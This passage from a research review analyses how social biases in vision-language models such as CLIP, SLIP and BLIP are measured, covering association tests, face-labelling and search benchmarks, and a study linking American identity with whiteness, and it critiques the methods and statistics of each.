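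None of the seven models was CLIP, which seems to have much less of this problem. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) found that the average similarity between CLIP's word embeddings was below 0.25 in every layer. That reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, since Ono and colleagues found that three of ten results changed significance for word2vec, whose average similarity was only 0.06, while only one changed for RoBERTa, at 0.95. Whitening CLIP's text and image embeddings and repeating the published tests would show how much this problem affects their results.

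### Checks that support the tests

Researchers who use EATs have replied to several of these criticisms. To make the choice of examples less arbitrary, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* replaced the usual pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures with ones that people had rated. This reduced the variance of d across models and tests by 4.8% overall and by 34% in text-only tests. The average directions for each group stayed the same. Poorly chosen words therefore seem to explain a good part of the noise in text-only tests, while most of the overall variation has other causes. Lower variance doesn't prove that the new scores are more accurate.

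Another check tests associations that almost everyone shares. In the same study, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, and instruments more than weapons, with an average d above 1 in all four combinations of text and images. If a model fails this check, there is probably a problem with the measurement, as there was for GPT-2 before whitening. Passing it shows that the test can detect a strong association, but not that it accurately measures weaker associations involving people.

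In that study, 79% of results had the same direction as in people. This includes the flower and instrument tests, which made up 8 of the 26 tests. If all of those matched the direction in people, about 69% of the results for gender, race and age did too, compared with 50% if the directions were random. That supports conclusions about averages over many models more than about a single model.

Comparisons with facts outside the model are stronger evidence. The correlation of 0.90 with women's share of occupations is hard to explain as an accident of the word lists. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tested names from an experiment that sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview, and GloVe associated those names more with pleasantness. This shows that the text and the employers' decisions favoured the same group, but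 not that an embedding with this bias would cause such decisions.

To test whether a bias appears in use, Wolfe and colleagues generated 1,000 captions for each photograph with a system that relies on CLIP's ViT-B/32. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was partly clothed. This agrees with the model's large effect sizes for anger and sadness. But the captions also mentioned happiness about half as often, although the EAT effect size for happiness was only 0.22 and not statistically significant. A small effect size is therefore weak evidence that a system built on CLIP will describe two groups the same way.

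## Measuring bias with labels and image search

An association test averages similarities over lists of words and pictures, but CLIP's users get a label or a page of images. Labelling tests and search tests are closer to that use. In a labelling test, the model chooses among several texts for each face. In a search test, it ranks faces by similarity to a query such as "a photo of an honest person", and the tester records which groups rank highest. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that biases in the embeddings carry over into search results, though its design doesn't fully establish cause and effect.

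### OpenAI's labelling test

In 2021, OpenAI published a test of how CLIP labels faces. The test used 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a set of faces cropped from Flickr photographs and nearly balanced by race. Annotators had assigned each face one of two genders, one of seven races and one of nine age ranges. CLIP chose from labels for each combination of race and gender, to which OpenAI added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

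CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

| Race label in FairFace | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

In the non-human column, the rate for Black people is almost twice the next highest, which echoes an old racist insult. The crime column is harder to explain. White people have the highest rate, even though crime words are less common than average in LAION-400M's captions for white people.

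The forced choice may be responsible. CLIP assigns a crime label only if that label scores higher than every race-and-gender label, and it often doesn't match white faces to its "white" labels. When OpenAI tested race classification separately, CLIP was right for 58.3% of white faces and 91.3% of the others. In an invented example, a white man's picture and an East Asian man's picture both have a similarity of 0.250 with "thief". If the first has 0.245 with "white man" and the second has 0.270 with "East Asian man", CLIP labels only the white man a thief. How often CLIP assigns crime labels to a group therefore depends on the competing labels as well as on how strongly it associates the group with crime.

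Children and teenagers had the highest rates until OpenAI added the label "child". The table gives the share of faces given a crime label or a non-human label.

| Age | Without "child" | With "child" |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding one word to the list of labels removed most of the harm to young children without any change to the model, so whoever writes the list shares responsibility for the result. But the new word did little for adults, and a user who leaves it out will get the old error rates.

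Users can also set a threshold and keep every label whose probability exceeds it. OpenAI tried this on photographs of members of the US Congress, with 300 occupations as labels. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. CLIP produced these stereotyped occupation labels even though it had identified the gender of every member correctly.

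### Who counts as a "person"

Wolfe and Caliskan used FairFace to test when CLIP scores a label that leaves out race, gender or age higher than labels that include it. For each of 86,744 faces, they used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model to compare "a photo of a person" with seven texts of the form "a photo of a [race] person". They counted a face only if the neutral text scored higher than all seven. They then repeated the test with two gender labels and with nine age ranges.

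| Competing labels | Group | "Person" ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Race | White | 47.9% |
| Race | Middle Eastern | Under 17% |
| Race | Each of the other five groups | 5.0% or less |
| Gender | Men | 26.7% |
| Gender | Women | 15.2% |
| Age | 30–39 | 57.9% |
| Age | Over 70 | 6.7% |
| Age | Under 10 | Under 1% |

Words omitted from captions and the size of each group in the training data can both contribute to such defaults. Some differences appear only when two attributes are combined. CLIP ranked "person" above every age label for 47.4% of men in their fifties but only 25.3% of women the same age, so it favors age labels earlier in life for women than for men.

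This test records which text scores higher but not by how much, so a lead of 0.0001 counts the same as a lead of 0.05. The wording could also affect the rates. "A photo of a male person" is an odd phrase that few captions contain, and "a photo of a man" might score higher than the neutral text more often. But the phrase for women is just as odd, so the wording doesn't obviously explain the gap between the genders.

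A newer test with very different pictures also found that CLIP treats men as the default. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. The people had consented to this use and stated their own pronouns. The dataset has six pronoun categories, whereas FairFace has only two genders. When CLIP had to choose among 16 texts about gender, it chose one that left gender unspecified for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". It often got gender wrong when a person's hair didn't fit the stereotype, as with long-haired men.

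Xiang and colleagues also used full scenes, which show the setting that cropped faces leave out. CLIP more often labelled the setting as rural when the person had African or Asian ancestry. Some of this difference could be accurate, since the photographs come from different places. Hiding the person is a better test of bias, and it made CLIP more accurate on indoor scenes and less accurate on outdoor ones, especially for people of African ancestry. This suggests that CLIP treats the presence of a person as evidence that the scene is outdoors.

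The same study tested BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, with open-ended questions. When asked why someone was likeable, BLIP-2 often gave answers such as "because she is a woman", though the question had not mentioned gender. It used the wrong pronoun about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he".

### Faces between two racial groups

Hypodescent is the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. In the United States it is also called the one-drop rule. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) looked for it in CLIP by adapting an experiment that psychologists had run on people.

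The researchers started with studio portraits of volunteers who had stated their own race. They used an image generator to blend a Black, Asian or Latino person's face into a white person's face of the same gender, in a series of 21 images that changed in steps of 5%. They made 1,000 series for each pair of groups, and compared each image's similarity to the text "a photo of a white person" with its similarity to the text for the other group. The table shows how often the image was more similar to the other group's text.

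| Series | 75% minority face | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–white women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Latina–white women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
| Black–white women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Black–white men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Asian–white men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino–white men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

At the midpoint, CLIP clearly favored the minority label for all three groups of women and narrowly favored it for Black–white men, but not for Asian–white or Latino–white men. Earlier psychological research had found that people show a stronger effect for men, so CLIP's pattern doesn't simply match the human one.

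CLIP's loss could produce some of this effect even if no caption writer followed the one-drop rule. Suppose that the training data has four times as many white people as Black people, that captions use each race label only for its own group, and that captions for an in-between face are an even mixture of the two groups' captions. The ideal score divides a label's probability for a given image by its overall frequency, so the rate at which captions mention race cancels. This leaves ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for the Black label and ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for the white one. The Black label scores higher because it is rarer, and the two would tie only for a face with 20% of its caption mixture from the Black group. But this reasoning applies equally to men and women, so it can't explain why the effect is so much stronger for women.

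Along each series, similarity to "white" hardly changed, while similarity to the other label varied much more. Similarity to "white" also correlated more strongly with similarity to "person" (0.60 to 0.82) than similarity to the other groups' labels did (0.11 to 0.40). Wolfe and colleagues conclude that white is CLIP's default race. In the Black–white series, faces more similar to the Black label also tended to be closer to unpleasant words, with correlations of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women.

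Two features of the design limit the result. A blend halfway in the generator's internal numbers may not look halfway to a person, and the main comparison allowed only two answers. When "mixed race" was also an option for the Black–white male series, it scored highest for the faces in the middle.

### Counting who comes first in a search

The usual measure for search is MaxSkew, which the comparison of CLIP and SLIP also used. For any number of groups, with k for the number of top-ranked images counted, the formula is

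MaxSkew@k = max over groups g of ln( share of g in the top k / target share of g )

If 70 of the top 100 faces are men and the target is 50%, the ratio of actual to target share is 1.4 for men and 0.6 for women. MaxSkew is the natural log of the larger ratio, ln 1.4, or about 0.34. With equal targets, the highest possible MaxSkew is ln 2, or 0.69, for two groups and ln 7, or 1.95, for seven. A higher score for race than for gender therefore doesn't by itself mean more bias.

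Chance alone produces a positive MaxSkew score. If a model picked 100 faces at random from a large balanced set, MaxSkew for gender would average about 0.075, and with 1,000 faces about 0.025. The measure also doesn't show which group is ahead. A query that returns 70% men and another that returns 70% women both score 0.34, so their average is also 0.34.

The target share matters even more. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) aims for equal shares among 10,954 FairFace faces, and *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) also measures against equal shares. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) instead uses each group's share of the images being searched. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) does too, but takes the largest logarithm regardless of sign, so that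 a missing group can set the score. The same search result can therefore get very different scores:

| Target for men | Measure | Score for 70 men in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | MaxSkew | 0.34 |
| 60%, as in the images searched | MaxSkew | 0.15 |
| 70%, as in the images searched | MaxSkew | 0 |
| 50% | Largest logarithm, ignoring the sign | 0.51 |

An early search test of CLIP shows how much the measured bias can depend on the basis for comparison. In a 2021 study by Wang, Liu and Wang, described by Girrbach and colleagues, CLIP searched 1,000 COCO images using gender-neutral queries, and about 6.4 of the top 10 pictures showed men. That is a clear skew compared with equal shares. But in COCO's validation images, annotators labelled twice as many people male as female. If the 1,000 test images have a similar mix, a search that ignored gender would also return mostly men, about as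 many as CLIP did, because the collection contains more pictures of them.

Measuring bias also requires deciding which queries should be neutral. Berg and colleagues accept that a search for "19th century dockworker" should return more men, and they test only words such as "honest", "lazy" and "criminal". They exclude pairs such as "happy" and "sad", which depend on facial expression. Equal shares are easy to defend for the words they test when the set of faces is balanced, because a face doesn't show whether someone is honest. The same lack of visual evidence makes the test artificial. A real search for "nurse" returns photographs with uniforms and hospital beds, whereas cropped faces give the model only slight cues for ranking.

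### A search test with 374 words

So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy) applies the search test to many more words than earlier studies. Hamidieh and colleagues chose 374 words in ten categories: appearance, behaviour, education and employment, crime and justice, health, portrayal in the media, politics, religion, occupation, and stereotypes. They took some words from earlier studies and picked others from suggestions by GPT-3.5. For each word, they retrieved the 100 FairFace faces with the highest similarity to a text such as "a photo of an ambitious person".

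They score each result with normalised entropy, −Σ p ln p / ln n, where p is each group's share and n is the number of groups. Equal shares give 1, and a result containing only one group gives 0. A result with 70 men and 30 women scores 0.88, so the score can be fairly close to 1 even when the imbalance is sizeable.

The four models were OpenAI's ViT-B/32; a larger OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B; FaceCLIP, trained on LAION's pictures of faces; and DebiasCLIP, adjusted with Berg and colleagues' method to reduce gender bias. Gender bias was by far strongest for occupations, and racial bias was strongest for religion, politics and education. OpenCLIP had the least racial bias and the most gender bias, while DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias and the most racial bias. A single overall score would hide these differences. The models differ in size, training data and purpose, so the comparison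 doesn't identify their cause.

When race and gender were combined, more than half of the faces OpenCLIP returned for "homemaker" were Indian women, and most of those for "maid" were women of colour. Hamidieh and colleagues report an effect size for single words that compares one group with everyone else. "Terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern people, a large effect. "Ambitious" was the behaviour word most associated with men (0.53), and "bossy" the one most associated with women (0.60).

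Other entries in their tables are much weaker than they look, because every group must have a top word in every category. The top political word for Black people is "populist", with a score of −0.07, so it fits them slightly less well than it fits everyone else. The top crime word for women is "abnormal", at 0.02.

Hamidieh and colleagues also looked for a source of the model's biases in LAION-400M captions that contain a gendered pronoun. Among these captions, 69% of those with "nurse" had a female pronoun and 74% of those with "CEO" had a male one. These percentages match the direction of the biases, but the pronoun may refer to someone other than the nurse or the CEO.

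### Other languages and countries

Nearly all of these tests use English queries. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Turkish and Xhosa. They conclude that all three have more gender bias than English-only models, and that bias is stronger in languages with few captions or with grammatical gender.

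Their tables support a weaker conclusion, that scores vary widely between languages, so a result in English doesn't reliably predict results in other languages. The text gives one model, NLLB-CLIP, a score of 2.58 for linking gender with crime in English, but both tables give 0.07, which is lower than the score of any English-only model. Another model, M-CLIP, scores 0.87 in English, 1.27 in Turkish and 0.12 in Spanish, which doesn't fit a simple effect of grammatical gender.

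Al Sahili and colleagues also define "max skew" in an unusual way, as the relative difference between two groups' average similarities, which is unrelated to each group's share of the search results. By that definition, a score of 2.58 would require one group's average similarity to be 3.6 times the other's. CLIP's similarities between images and texts about people mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.3, so the scores may instead come from how often the models chose a label. If so, they can become very large when the label is rare.

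Translation adds another difficulty. The Spanish text for a dishonest person, "una foto de una persona deshonesta", uses feminine forms whatever the person's gender. Those forms could raise the text's similarity to pictures of women even without a stereotype about honesty.

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, gave four models texts of the form "a [trait] person from [country]" and recorded which country each model chose for faces from each racial group. For South Asian faces, BLIP-2 chose Bhutan 86% of the time with "criminal" and 99% with "lazy", but also 83% with "honest" and 81% with "smart". Because the rates are high for both negative and positive traits, they show that BLIP-2 represents a large region by one small country, and they give little evidence about which traits the model associates with Bhutan.

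### Backgrounds, objects and newer encoders

Photos of whole scenes are closer to real searches than cropped faces are, but they introduce other differences between the photos of men and those of women. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) studied four photo sets with gender labels. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each photo predicted the person's gender correctly 71–81% of the time.

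They then altered the pictures slightly and measured how much MaxSkew changed for three CLIP models and two newer encoders, SigLIP and CoCa. The queries named occupations or traits, and each test set had equal numbers of men and women. The table shows the size of the change, whether up or down, as a percentage of the original score.

| Encoder | A tenth of objects hidden (FACET photos) | Background slightly blurred (PHASE photos) | Brightness slightly changed (PHASE photos) |
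|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22% | 43% | 1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18% | 24% | 3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| SigLIP ViT-S/14 | 7% | 22% | 1% |
| CoCa ViT-L/14 | 18% | 30% | 1% |

Changing the brightness had little effect, which suggests that the other changes do not come only from disturbing the picture. SigLIP depended less than the other encoders on objects in these photographs, but it still depended on the background. For the query "a photo of an unkind person", only one of SigLIP's top ten pictures stayed in the top ten after a slight blur. On COCO, blurring also changed the ranking of the encoders by bias, so a small difference in MaxSkew is weak evidence that one encoder is fairer than another.

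Hirota and colleagues conclude that such scores reflect the surroundings more than gender, and recommend reporting how much a score changes under these alterations. The distinction matters for finding the cause of a bias or comparing models, but it matters less to someone searching a picture library. If women appear in kitchens more often than men do, a search that relies on kitchens will still return mostly women.

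## CLIP, SLIP and BLIP on the same test: race and American identity

Few bias studies have tested all three models. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) used the same photographs to test whether CLIP, SLIP and BLIP link being American with being white.

### The photographs, the psychology and the models

The photographs come from the Chicago Face Database, a collection for psychological research on race. It shows 597 volunteers recruited in the United States, who described themselves as Asian, Black, Latina/o or white. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and face the camera against a white background, and Wolfe and Caliskan used only the photographs with neutral expressions. Clothing, setting and expression therefore can't explain much of the difference between groups.

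The tests of CLIP, SLIP and BLIP are adapted from *American = White?* (Devos and Banaji, 2005). In one of that paper's studies, 135 students rated from 1 to 7 how American different groups are. According to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, the instructions asked them to think of citizens who were born and lived in the country. White Americans scored highest, followed by Black Americans and then Asian Americans. In reaction-time tests, participants paired American symbols more easily with white faces than with Asian ones. Asian American participants also showed this effect, but African American participants did not.

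A survey in the same research identified three traits as central to being American: patriotism, being born in the country, and treating people of all races equally. Participants thought Asian Americans were the least likely to be patriotic or native-born. They also thought white Americans were less likely than Asian or African Americans to treat everyone equally.

Wolfe and Caliskan used these versions of the models:

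| | CLIP | SLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
| Pretraining data | 400 million pairs | 15 million pairs | 129 million images |
| Fine-tuning | None | None | COCO for the association tests and for captions, question-answering data for questions |

### Associations with "we", patriotism and immigration

The first test, an embedding association test, compares faces with eight "we" words and eight "they" words. Devos and Banaji had used three of each ("we", "our", "ourselves" and "they", "other", "themselves"). Wolfe and Caliskan added close variants and words such as "familiar", "here" and "there".

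The other three tests each compare faces with a single text. The three texts describe a photo of a patriotic person, a photo of an immigrant to America, and a photo of someone who "treats people of all races and backgrounds equally". In the table, a positive d means white faces are closer than the other group's faces to the "we" words or to the text. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

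| Test | White compared with | CLIP | SLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words | Asian | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| | Black | −0.01 (n.s.) | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| | Latina/o | 0.45 | −0.49 | 0.65 |
| Patriotic | Asian | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| | Black | 0.52 | 1.23 | 0.32 |
| | Latina/o | 0.62 | 0.15 (n.s.) | 0.29 |
| Immigrant | Asian | −1.19 | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| | Black | −0.22 | 0.12 (n.s.) | −1.50 |
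| | Latina/o | −1.41 | −1.71 | −1.38 |
| Equal treatment | Asian | −1.31 | 0.84 | −0.97 |
| | Black | −1.96 | 1.05 | −3.10 |
| | Latina/o | −0.37 | 0.05 (n.s.) | −1.09 |

In five of the twelve rows, all three models have a significant effect in the same direction. These include the comparisons of white and Asian people on "we" words, patriotism and immigration, all three of which match the findings in people. The largest consistent effects are for immigration.

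The abstract claims more than these results support. It states that white people are more associated with in-group words than Asian, Black or Latina/o people are, but CLIP shows no difference between white and Black people, and SLIP's result for white and Latina/o people is reversed. It also states that white people are associated with being less likely to treat everyone equally, which holds for CLIP and BLIP but not for SLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan write that CLIP doesn't associate Black people with immigration more than it does white people, although their table marks the small effect of −0.22 as significant.

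None of these tests compares faces with a text such as "an American person". The "we" words and the patriotism text don't mention America. Devos and Banaji found that people pair "we" more easily with faces from their own ethnic group, so a person's result depends on their ethnic group. A model has no ethnic group, but its result could depend on whose pictures have first-person captions such as "our wedding", and therefore on who posts photographs with English text.

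Another problem is that the equal-treatment text contains the words "all races". Caption writers mention race more often for people who aren't white, so the word "races" alone could bring the text closer to those people's faces. If so, a text about treating some races badly would give similar results, but Wolfe and Caliskan didn't test one.

The immigration result may partly reflect a real difference, because Asian and Latino people in the United States are more likely than white people to have been born abroad. Even an association that is accurate on average can lead a model to treat individual citizens as foreigners.

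With hundreds of faces, even a modest difference on one sentence is statistically significant, but Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that another wording might give a different result. They also calculated d from the spread within each group, which allows values beyond ±2. With the standard formula for an embedding association test, BLIP's −3.10 would be about −1.7.

### Ranking faces by state

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether the models associate each US state with the groups who live there. For the 50 states and the District of Columbia, they did the following:

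1. They drew 108 faces at random from each of the four groups, 432 in all.
2. They ranked these faces by similarity to a text about someone who lives in the state.
3. They counted how many of the top 108 faces belonged to each group.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the counts.

They then compared the results with 2019 census estimates. The table gives the correlation for each group. R² is the share of the variation between states that a regression on all four groups explains.

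| | CLIP | BLIP | SLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Black | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Latina/o | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| All groups (R²) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The text of the paper gives an R² of 0.33 for SLIP instead. Wolfe and Caliskan note that the order of the models matches the amount of data they were trained on. The amount of data is a plausible explanation, since a model needs many captions to learn about all the states, but three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

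Compared with census shares, the models returned more Asian and Black faces and fewer white faces. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the models also reflect attitudes about identity, but the test's design alone could produce this result. Each group made up a quarter of the faces, so a random ranking would return 25% white faces for every state, far below the white share of most states' populations.

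CLIP's ideal score would have a similar effect. Suppose a country is 85% white and 15% Black, one state is 70% white and 30% Black, and captions name people's home states equally often for both groups. Black people are twice as common in the state as in the country, while white people are 0.82 times as common. Every Black face would therefore rank above every white face for that state, even though most of its residents are white.

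The number of Black faces returned for a state also correlated with the average implicit racial bias of white people living there, at 0.64 for CLIP (0.63 in the abstract) and 0.69 for BLIP. The actual Black share of the state's population correlated with that bias at 0.60. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that white people's bias is stronger where the public associates the state more with Black people. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because neither model's correlation differs significantly from the one for population share. With 51 places, a standard test for the difference between two such correlations gives t = 0.8 for CLIP and 1.1 for BLIP.

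### "Is this person an American?"

Wolfe and Caliskan tested only BLIP in this part of the study, because the other two models can't answer questions. They asked it "Is this person an American?" and "What state does this person live in?" about every photograph.

| Group | "Yes" to American | Most common states given |
|---|---|---|
| White | 96.7% | New York 65.0%, Ohio 29.0% |
| Black | 68.5% | South Carolina 46.7%, New York 46.7% |
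| Latina/o | 61.1% | California 63.9%, New York 26.9% |
| Asian | 2.8% | China 53.2%, California 33.9% |

The groups fall in the same order as in the students' ratings. BLIP's answers also contradict each other. It placed at least 90.8% of the Latina/o people in a US state but classified only 61.1% as American. It placed a third of the Asian people in California, so it must have placed at least 31% of the Asian people there while classifying them as not American.

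Wolfe and Caliskan don't report who was a citizen, so the correct percentages are unknown. But citizenship rates are very unlikely to differ this much between groups of volunteers recruited in the same country.

The percentages also don't show the probability BLIP assigned to each answer. In an invented example, the probability of "yes" averages 53% for white people and 47% for Asian people, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points in each group. If the model always gives the more probable answer, it answers "yes" for 97% of the white people and 3% of the Asian people. Uniform photographs make such extreme results more likely because the probabilities then vary less within each group. The harm to a user is the same whether the difference in probability is small or large, but a small difference might be easier to correct. Reporting the probabilities would show how large the difference is.

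### Race in BLIP's captions

Salesforce's *BLIP models* page lists 2.36 million downloads for BLIP's smaller captioner and 198,000 for the more popular of the two question-answering versions.

Wolfe and Caliskan generated captions with BLIP, using nucleus sampling at five thresholds from 50% to 90%. Depending on the threshold, the captions mentioned race or ethnicity for 13–37% of the Asian people and 2–18% of the Black people. They never mentioned it for white people, and mentioned it for Latina/o people only when mislabeling them as Asian or Black.

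The direction is the same as in COCO's human captions, but the rates are much higher. COCO's writers named race for Black people 0.54% of the time. The difference may be partly because the portraits are uniform and leave little else to describe. At low thresholds, nearly every caption was something like "a photo of a man wearing a grey shirt".

Some captions were offensive or false. Several called Asian or Latina women "oriental". Others described Black people as having afros or dreadlocks that they didn't have, described men as wearing black ties, or commented on the size of women's chests, though the photographs are headshots.

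BLIP's captions never mentioned white people's race, which Wolfe and Caliskan treat as a sign that the model's default person is white. The captions are weaker evidence about who counts as American. Of those that named a Black person's race, 93% used "African American", while Asian people were always called "Asian" and never "Asian American". *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* reports a similar pattern in descriptions by InstructBLIP, a later Salesforce model, where "American" is among the words most associated with Black people rather than white people. Both results probably reflect the common phrase "African American" more than any belief about nationality.

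### A CLIP-guided image generator

CLIP can't produce pictures itself, so Wolfe and Caliskan used it to guide an image generator, a version of VQGAN trained on paintings. The combined program started from one of the photographs and changed it in 200 steps, each meant to raise CLIP's similarity score between the picture and the text "an American person". The researchers measured the average brightness of a small square on the forehead.

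For Black people, brightness rose from 134.8 to 181.9 in the first 80 steps, a 35% increase. The peak increase was 20% for Latina/o people, 16% for white people and 13% for Asian people. Later, the program added flags, bald eagles and long blonde hair, which often covered the forehead.

This experiment has no control text. Running the program with "a person" or "a Chinese person" would show whether the word "American" caused the change or whether this generator brightens faces regardless of the text. The second explanation is a serious possibility because white faces also became lighter, and by more than Asian faces. Percentages also exaggerate the difference between groups, because the same increase in brightness is a larger percentage of a darker starting value.

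Forehead brightness is also a crude measure of skin tone. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two newer image generators, warns that raw pixel values can reflect lighting as well as skin tone. Its method corrects the colour balance using the background, selects only facial skin, and measures colour on a scale designed to match human perception.

Without a starting photograph, the program mostly drew flags, eagles and the word "American". Wolfe and Caliskan observed that the people it drew were white and mostly blonde, but considered these results too inconsistent to support a numerical claim.

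### Race and nationality in the question-answering data

BLIP's answers may reflect data that was not in its pretraining set. To build the question-answering version, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP on VQA 2.0, a set of questions and human answers about COCO photographs, and on more questions from Visual Genome.

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, examined how VQA 2.0's answers connect race and nationality. They selected questions containing "race" or "ethnicity" and counted the nationalities that appear in the answers with each race.

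| Race in the answers | Most common nationality | Share of nationality answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African | American, including "African American" | 65% |
| Asian or Oriental | Chinese | 42% |
| White or Caucasian | American | 33% |

Japanese and Indian followed Chinese for Asian people, at 13% and 12%. Hirota and colleagues attribute the pattern to annotators with a US-centred view.

The question "Is this person an American?" can't be answered from a portrait. A photograph rarely shows someone's nationality, so annotators who were asked such questions had to guess. Hirota and colleagues found stereotyped answers about race in VQA 2.0, Visual Genome and OK-VQA. They found none in Visual7W, whose makers removed questions that can't be answered from the picture, or in GQA, where a program generated the questions from lists of visible objects.

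The link between "Asian" and "Chinese" fits BLIP's tendency to answer "China". But in the same data, "American" is linked more closely to Black people than to white people, the opposite of BLIP's answers. The selection is also small, at 799 of 658,000 questions. Hirota and colleagues did not count questions such as "Is this man American?", which would be more relevant but don't contain the words "race" or "ethnicity".

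Fine-tuning on VQA 2.0 is a possible source of BLIP's answers about Asian people, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. It also can't explain the word "oriental" in BLIP's captions. That word appears 23 times as an answer in VQA 2.0, but the captioner was a separate model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO's captions.

To find where the bias enters, researchers could measure how well faces match "an American person" in BLIP before and after it is fine-tuned for question answering. A large gap between white and Asian people before fine-tuning would suggest that the bias comes from pretraining. Researchers could also fine-tune another copy without the questions about race and nationality to test whether those questions contribute to the bias.

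### Why the differences between the models are hard to explain

When SLIP gives a different result from CLIP, the image-only loss is one of several possible causes. SLIP also learned from far fewer image-text pairs, all with photographs from Flickr, and its encoder divides pictures into smaller patches than this version of CLIP does, so the study can't show that the image-only loss reversed the result for "we" words or for equal treatment. A CLIP model trained on SLIP's pairs would have been a better comparison.

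BLIP differs in even more ways, since it started from an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet and the language model BERT, and was trained with two additional losses. The version in the association tests had also been fine-tuned on COCO's human-written captions, while CLIP and SLIP had no fine-tuning.

CapFilt, BLIP's procedure for rewriting and filtering captions, may change the words that these tests depend on. Its filter rejected the web text "a week spent at our rented beach house in Sandbridge" and kept the machine-written caption "an outdoor walkway on a grass covered hill", which has neither the word "our" nor a place name. If this happened often, BLIP had less chance to learn who appears with "we" words and which people live where. That could be one reason, besides the amount of data, why BLIP matched the census less closely than CLIP.

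All three models associate white people more than Asian people with "we" words and patriotism, and less with "immigrant". They were trained on different data with different losses, so one company's dataset or one loss is unlikely to be responsible. A shared cause could be English-language web text, which all three learned from, or some feature of the faces and test sentences, which were the same for every model.

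### Earlier and later tests

No published study seems to have replicated the three-model comparison. Repeating it would take few resources because the models and code are public, and researchers could use several wordings for each text.

Before this study, Steed and Caliskan had run a related test on models trained only on images, using pictures to represent "American" and "foreign". White faces were closer than Asian faces to the American pictures, with a d of 0.47 for SimCLRv2 and 0.25 for iGPT. Neither result was significant, and the test had only six faces per group, so it doesn't settle whether a model can learn this association without text.

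In 2025, Madasu and colleagues had BLIP-2 match faces to texts such as "a person from China". It matched 67% of white faces to the United States and 80% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo. This agrees with BLIP's tendency to call white people American more often than it does Black people. But the United States was an option only for white and Black faces, so the test doesn't measure how often BLIP-2 would match Asian or Latino faces to it. The result also changed with the wording, and BLIP-2 matched 54% of white faces to Ukraine when the text described "a smart person" from each country.

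*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its pictures of "a person" were most similar to its pictures of light-skinned Western men. An inspection of its pictures of Americans found no Indigenous people. These results support the idea of a white default, though Stable Diffusion is a different kind of model from CLIP, SLIP and BLIP.

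A better test of nationality would vary it separately from race. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with newer models. On a questionnaire about moral values, the models' distinctive pattern of results for the United States appeared for white, Black, Latino and East Asian people, but was much weaker for Middle Eastern people.

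## How much bias comes from data, size, architecture and objective

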